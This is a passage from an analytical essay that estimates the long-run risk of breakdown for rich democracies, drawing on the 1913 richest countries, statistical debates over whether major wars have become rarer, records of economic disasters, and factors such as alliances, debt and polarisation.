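| One shared fate | 75 | 4% | 87% | 1.3% | 40% |

Laplace's assumption about plausible risks is arbitrary. Another common choice, which gives more weight to very low risks, roughly halves the yearly estimates. That is a much smaller difference than the one between the top and bottom rows, which differ by a factor of about 20. Treisman's estimate for the United States on the Polity scale, 0.04 percent a year, is close to the top row because his model also treats countries' breakdowns as separate events after allowing for their circumstances.

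By Laplace's rule, the chance that at least one of the twenty countries breaks down within 50 years is about 40 percent, whether their risks are independent or entirely shared. If the risks are independent, a breakdown would probably be limited to one country, perhaps two, with stable neighbours that can help. If the risks are shared, either no country breaks down or many do at about the same time.

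A forecaster unsure which description is right could give a one in ten chance to the countries sharing a fate and otherwise treat them as independent. That would put a single country's 50-year risk at about 7 percent, with more than half of it coming from the possibility of a shared fate.

### The fifteen richest countries of 1913

Another weakness of the list of twenty is that people drew it up knowing how the century had gone. It omits Argentina and Uruguay, which were among the richest countries in the world before the First World War. We can remove the hindsight by choosing countries by their status at an earlier date and then following them.

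By Maddison's estimates, the fifteen richest countries in 1913 were the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Britain, Canada, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Argentina, Germany, France, Austria, Uruguay and Sweden. By 1950, eight of them had suffered occupation, a change of regime or hyperinflation.

| Country | Occupation | Regime change | Hyperinflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1914–18, 1940–44 | None | None |
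| Netherlands | 1940–45 | None | None |
| Denmark | 1940–45 | None | None |
| France | Part in 1914–18, then 1940–44 | 1940, 1944 | None |
| Germany | Part from 1918, all from 1945 | 1918, 1933, 1945 | 1922–23 |
| Austria | Annexed 1938, occupied 1945 | 1918, 1933, 1938, 1945 | 1921–22 |
| Argentina | None | 1930, 1943 | None |
| Uruguay | None | 1933 | None |
| The other seven | None | None | None |

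The order near the bottom of the fifteen is uncertain. Maddison explains in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) that only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and that he could use none of them. His figure for New Zealand is a proxy. Chile was close behind Sweden, and replacing Sweden with Chile, where soldiers forced out the president in 1924, would raise the count from eight to nine.

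Counting each country's years until its first such event gives eight events in 388 country-years, or about 2 percent a year. That is ten times the upper limit for the postwar democracies if their risks are independent. But only three crises account for all eight events: the First World War (Belgium, Germany and Austria), the Depression (Argentina and Uruguay) and the Second World War (Denmark, the Netherlands and France).

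A forecaster in 1913 could have made the same mistake as a reader who relies on the top row of the last table. Between 1874 and 1913, thirteen of the fifteen countries had no occupation, fall of a regime or hyperinflation. The exceptions were Uruguay, where soldiers ruled for part of the period, and Argentina, which had armed revolts. If the thirteen countries' 520 country-years are treated as independent, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the risk at 0.6 percent a year, or 19 percent over the next 37 years. By 1950, six of the thirteen, or 46 percent, had experienced at least one of the three endings.

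The democracies did better than the group as a whole. Ten of the fifteen countries had governments that answered to an elected parliament or president in 1913, though most of them denied women the vote. Germany occupied four of these ten, and France's republic gave way to the Vichy regime after its defeat. None of the ten lost its democracy to its own soldiers or politicians unless it had first been invaded.

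Wealth lasted better than political order. According to *Prosperity then and now* (2019), a post on the New Zealand economics blog Croaking Cassandra, most of the richest countries of 1900 are still among the richest. But of the five in the southern hemisphere, only Australia has kept its place. Argentina, Uruguay and Chile had dropped out of the top group before they fell to military rule in the 1970s, so a list of rich countries drawn up in 1960 leaves out those breakdowns.

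### Whether major wars have become rarer

Invasion has ended more rich democracies than any domestic cause, so the future of today's rich democracies depends partly on whether large wars have become less likely. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over thousands of years. His evidence for the period since 1945, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the "long peace", is that the great powers have not fought each other since the Korean War and that western European states have not fought each other at all. Battle deaths as a share of world population fell by more than 90 percent between the early 1950s and the 2000s. Pinker attributes the decline in violence to trade, democracy and international organisations, among other causes. *Organized violence as a never-ending story*, written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine,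 points out that he also admits nobody can know which century was the worst.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the long peace could be luck. He studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those that killed at least 26,625 soldiers, as large. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

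He then simulated histories in which the risk never changed. Each simulation kept the real dates on which the 95 wars began but drew each war's size at random from the 95 real sizes. In 62 percent of the simulations, a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940 occurred. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to become statistically distinguishable from chance. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, this would take only a few decades less.

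Clauset's test suits someone who noticed the calm first and then asked whether it was unusual. Someone who had predicted a change in 1945, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, could use a stricter test. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, there would be about a 10 percent chance that five or fewer fell in the last 64. Extending the data to 2025, with Ukraine as the only large war between states since 2004, lowers the chance to about 5 percent. This is modest evidence of a real change, and the choice of starting point makes it look stronger than it is, because the comparison period includes both world wars.

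The test has little power to show whether war has become less likely. Clauset accepts that it may have, but concludes that any change can't have been dramatic. If nothing has changed, his model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about 25 percent over 50 years. If such a war again led to the occupation of four in ten rich democracies, the average country's risk of occupation over 50 years would be about 10 percent. Nuclear weapons make that assumption very uncertain, because a war between great powers might now end quickly or destroy far more.

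Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from a longer record. They compiled 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Those that killed at least five million were 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts arrive at random, a gap of 60 years or more should occur about half the time, so the postwar gap is not evidence for or against a decline in such conflicts. They also found that a few enormous wars account for so much of the total death toll that the average toll in the record understates the true average, probably by a factor of at least 1.5.

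Part of the dispute is about whether to count war deaths in absolute terms or relative to world population. Pinker uses deaths per head of world population, which makes ancient wars look larger relative to recent ones. When Cirillo and Taleb rescale their data in this way, the interval between conflicts of five million deaths falls from 93 years to 35. Clauset objects that world population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that there is little evidence that war deaths rise in proportion to population.

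Whether conflict between countries has become more common depends on whether disputes are counted in total or per pair of countries. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2011) found that the number of pairs of countries in a military dispute rose by about 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2001. Most of those disputes were far smaller than wars, and some were only displays of force. The number of possible pairs rose from about 1,000 to more than 17,000 over the same period, so the average pair was less likely to be in a dispute in 2001 than in the 1870s. Rich countries started about as many disputes as poor ones.

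In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often countries used force against those they could realistically fight. The rate rose during the Cold War and fell only after it ended. He found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow into very large ones.

For rich democracies, these worldwide counts may be too broad. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of research on prediction, the sociologist Michael Mann objects that the long peace describes only western Europe and North America, but most of the twenty countries are there. None of the large wars between states since 1945 took place on the territory of any of the twenty. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, including when pairs of countries are taken separately. Under such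 a law, the risk of a new conflict falls the longer a pair has been at peace. The 81 years since France and Germany last fought would then make another war between them less likely, even if the chance of a large war somewhere in the world has not changed.

### Earlier calms that ended

Europeans have mistaken long periods of peace for permanent peace before. In the 1850s, the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that wars "have been becoming less frequent" and noted that his country had recently been at peace for nearly forty years. The Crimean War had already broken that peace, but he treated it as an exception. *Forecasting* compares such reasoning to shooting at a wall and then painting the target around the bullet holes.

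The calm from 1871 to 1914 resembles the present one more closely. No great power fought another in western Europe for 43 years. Trade grew, and most rich countries kept their currencies tied to gold. In his prewar bestseller *The Great Illusion*, the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because war would destroy the credit on which modern wealth depended. He was largely right about the costs, but governments still went to war in 1914.

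Wars outside western Europe gave people in 1913 reason to be less confident that peace would last. Russia and Japan had fought a large war in 1904–05, and the Balkan states fought two in 1912 and 1913. The war in Ukraine is a similar reason for caution today. The important difference is that Europe's great powers belonged to two opposing alliances in 1914, whereas most of today's rich democracies are on the same side. That makes a war among them much less likely, but it also means a single war could involve nearly all of them.

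### Economic disasters before and after 1950

Severe depressions can also bring down regimes, as the Great Depression did in Argentina, Uruguay and Germany. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, defined an economic disaster as a cumulative fall of at least 10 percent in consumption or GDP per head. They found 95 consumption disasters in 24 countries and 152 GDP disasters in 36. In a normal year, a country had about a 3.6 percent chance of entering one. In the average disaster, consumption or GDP fell by 21 or 22 percent over about three and a half years.

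The 21 countries classed as members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had 69 GDP disasters in about 1,600 country-years from 1870 to 1945, or 4.3 percent a year. From 1946 to 2006 they had six in about 1,280 country-years, or 0.5 percent a year. Two of the six were the contractions in Britain and the United States in 1947, as war production ended. Measured by consumption, the same countries had nine postwar disasters, four of them in Iceland. The largest outside Iceland was a 14 percent fall in Finland in the early 1990s. Poorer countries still had 24 GDP disasters after the war.

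Without the two world wars, the contrast is smaller. The average standard deviation of yearly growth in GDP per head, a measure of how much growth varied, was 3.7 percentage points from 1870 to 1913, almost 9 from 1914 to 1947, and 2.8 from 1948 to 2006. Barro and Ursúa think better statistics explain most of the difference between the first and last periods. By this measure, the economies were nearly as steady before 1914 as after 1947. GDP disasters were still about four times as common in the earlier period, with 19 in 44 years, although six of those were in Greece.

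The data stop just before the financial crisis of 2008. Greek income per head then fell by about a quarter, and output in Britain and Spain fell by a tenth or more in 2020, during the pandemic. Disasters in rich countries have therefore been more frequent since 2006 than in the preceding half-century, but none ended a democracy. In Greece, a neo-Nazi party entered parliament in 2012 and lost all its seats in 2019.

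Barro and Ursúa treat each country's experience as separate evidence, though they acknowledge that wars and financial crises cross borders. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, allows disasters to strike many countries together and estimates that countries later regain about half of the average fall in consumption. Barro and Ursúa advise investors to judge American risks from the world's record, because the United States has probably had few disasters mostly through luck. Forecasts about its democracy should draw on the world's record for the same reason.

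### Reasons to expect the calm to last

The stability of rich democracies since 1950 is better evidence that they will last if it has identifiable causes that are still in place than if it was luck. Wealth is the cause best supported by research on democratic breakdown, but it does not explain why rich countries fared so much worse between 1914 and 1945.

Governments now manage financial panics better. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance. This was partly because the weakest banks had already closed. Deposit insurance probably helps stop runs, but the economists Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache later found that explicit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially in countries with weak regulation, because protected banks took more risks.

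Central banks have also learned from the Depression. The Federal Reserve allowed the American money supply to shrink by about a third between 1929 and 1933, and GDP per head fell by 29 percent. In 2008 it lent heavily, and GDP fell by about 4 percent. The two shocks differed in other ways, but most economists think the Federal Reserve's different response explains much of the gap between the two declines.

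The best evidence that welfare spending protects democracy comes from Germany, where Chancellor Heinrich Brüning raised taxes and cut spending during the slump between 1930 and 1932. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and three co-authors compared German districts and found that the Nazi vote rose more where the cuts and tax increases were larger. Such comparisons can't fully separate the effect of austerity from that of the slump, and no rich country has since tested the idea under comparable conditions.

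Alliances have been better at protecting states from conquest than at preserving democracy. No one has conquered a member of NATO, the American-led military alliance, since it was founded in 1949. But Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO, and Greece remained a member after army colonels seized power there.

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest explanation to test, because its success also means that events don't happen. By the rule of three, eighty-one years without a nuclear attack put an upper limit of 3.7 percent a year on the risk. That is consistent both with very reliable deterrence and with several narrow escapes, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Deterrence may also make wars rarer but more destructive, in which case we would expect a long peace before a failure.

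### Reasons to doubt it

Most of these protections depend partly on the United States. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato, cited by Harrison and Wolf, calls the peace among democracies "an imperial peace based on American power". The United States accounts for about 60 percent of NATO's military spending, and its nuclear guarantees cover most of the twenty countries. Another political scientist, Seva Gunitsky, found that the twentieth century's waves of democracy and autocracy followed sudden changes in the relative power of the leading states. Democracies multiplied after 1918, 1945 and 1989, while autocracies gained after the Depression weakened the democratic powers. This pattern is the best evidence that the stability of the twenty countries is linked. It does not show that a gradual American retreat would have the same effect as a sudden collapse, and European countries have already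 begun to spend more on their own defence.

Government debt in advanced economies rose from about 70 percent of GDP in 2007 to about 110 percent in 2025. High debt alone is a weak predictor of breakdown. Britain owed about 250 percent of its GDP after the Second World War and cut that to around 50 percent by the late 1970s, helped by growth and inflation. Japan's debt has exceeded 200 percent of GDP for more than a decade. The greater danger is a financial crisis that indebted governments can't afford to contain. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30 percent on average after a financial crisis. The effect mostly faded within ten years.

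Ageing adds to the pressure on budgets. Rich countries now have about 33 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, and the OECD projects about 52 by 2050. But older countries usually have less political unrest. The demographer Richard Cincotta found that countries with young populations were less likely to become liberal democracies, and more likely to lose that status if they did. Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations, has had slow growth and heavy debt for three decades without any serious threat to its democracy.

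Slow growth may do more harm where people had expected better. *How Democracies End* (Heideman 2020), a review of Przeworski's *Crises of Democracy*, describes Przeworski's worry that Europeans and Americans are losing a belief they had held since about 1820, that each generation would live better than the last. Raj Chetty and his colleagues found that about 90 percent of Americans born in 1940 earned more at age 30 than their parents had, after inflation, compared with about 50 percent of those born in the 1980s. Nobody has shown that such a decline raises the risk of breakdown, because no rich democracy has gone through one for long enough.

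Polarisation differs from the other dangers because it varies widely between countries. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured how much more warmly people felt toward their own party than toward others in 12 rich democracies over four decades. The gap grew fastest in the United States and shrank in several other countries, including Germany and Sweden. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found in an experiment that only a small fraction of American voters would abandon a candidate of their own party who behaved undemocratically. If polarisation were the only threat, a breakdown in one of the twenty countries would do little to endanger the others, except that most of them rely on the military power of the United States, the most polarised of the group.
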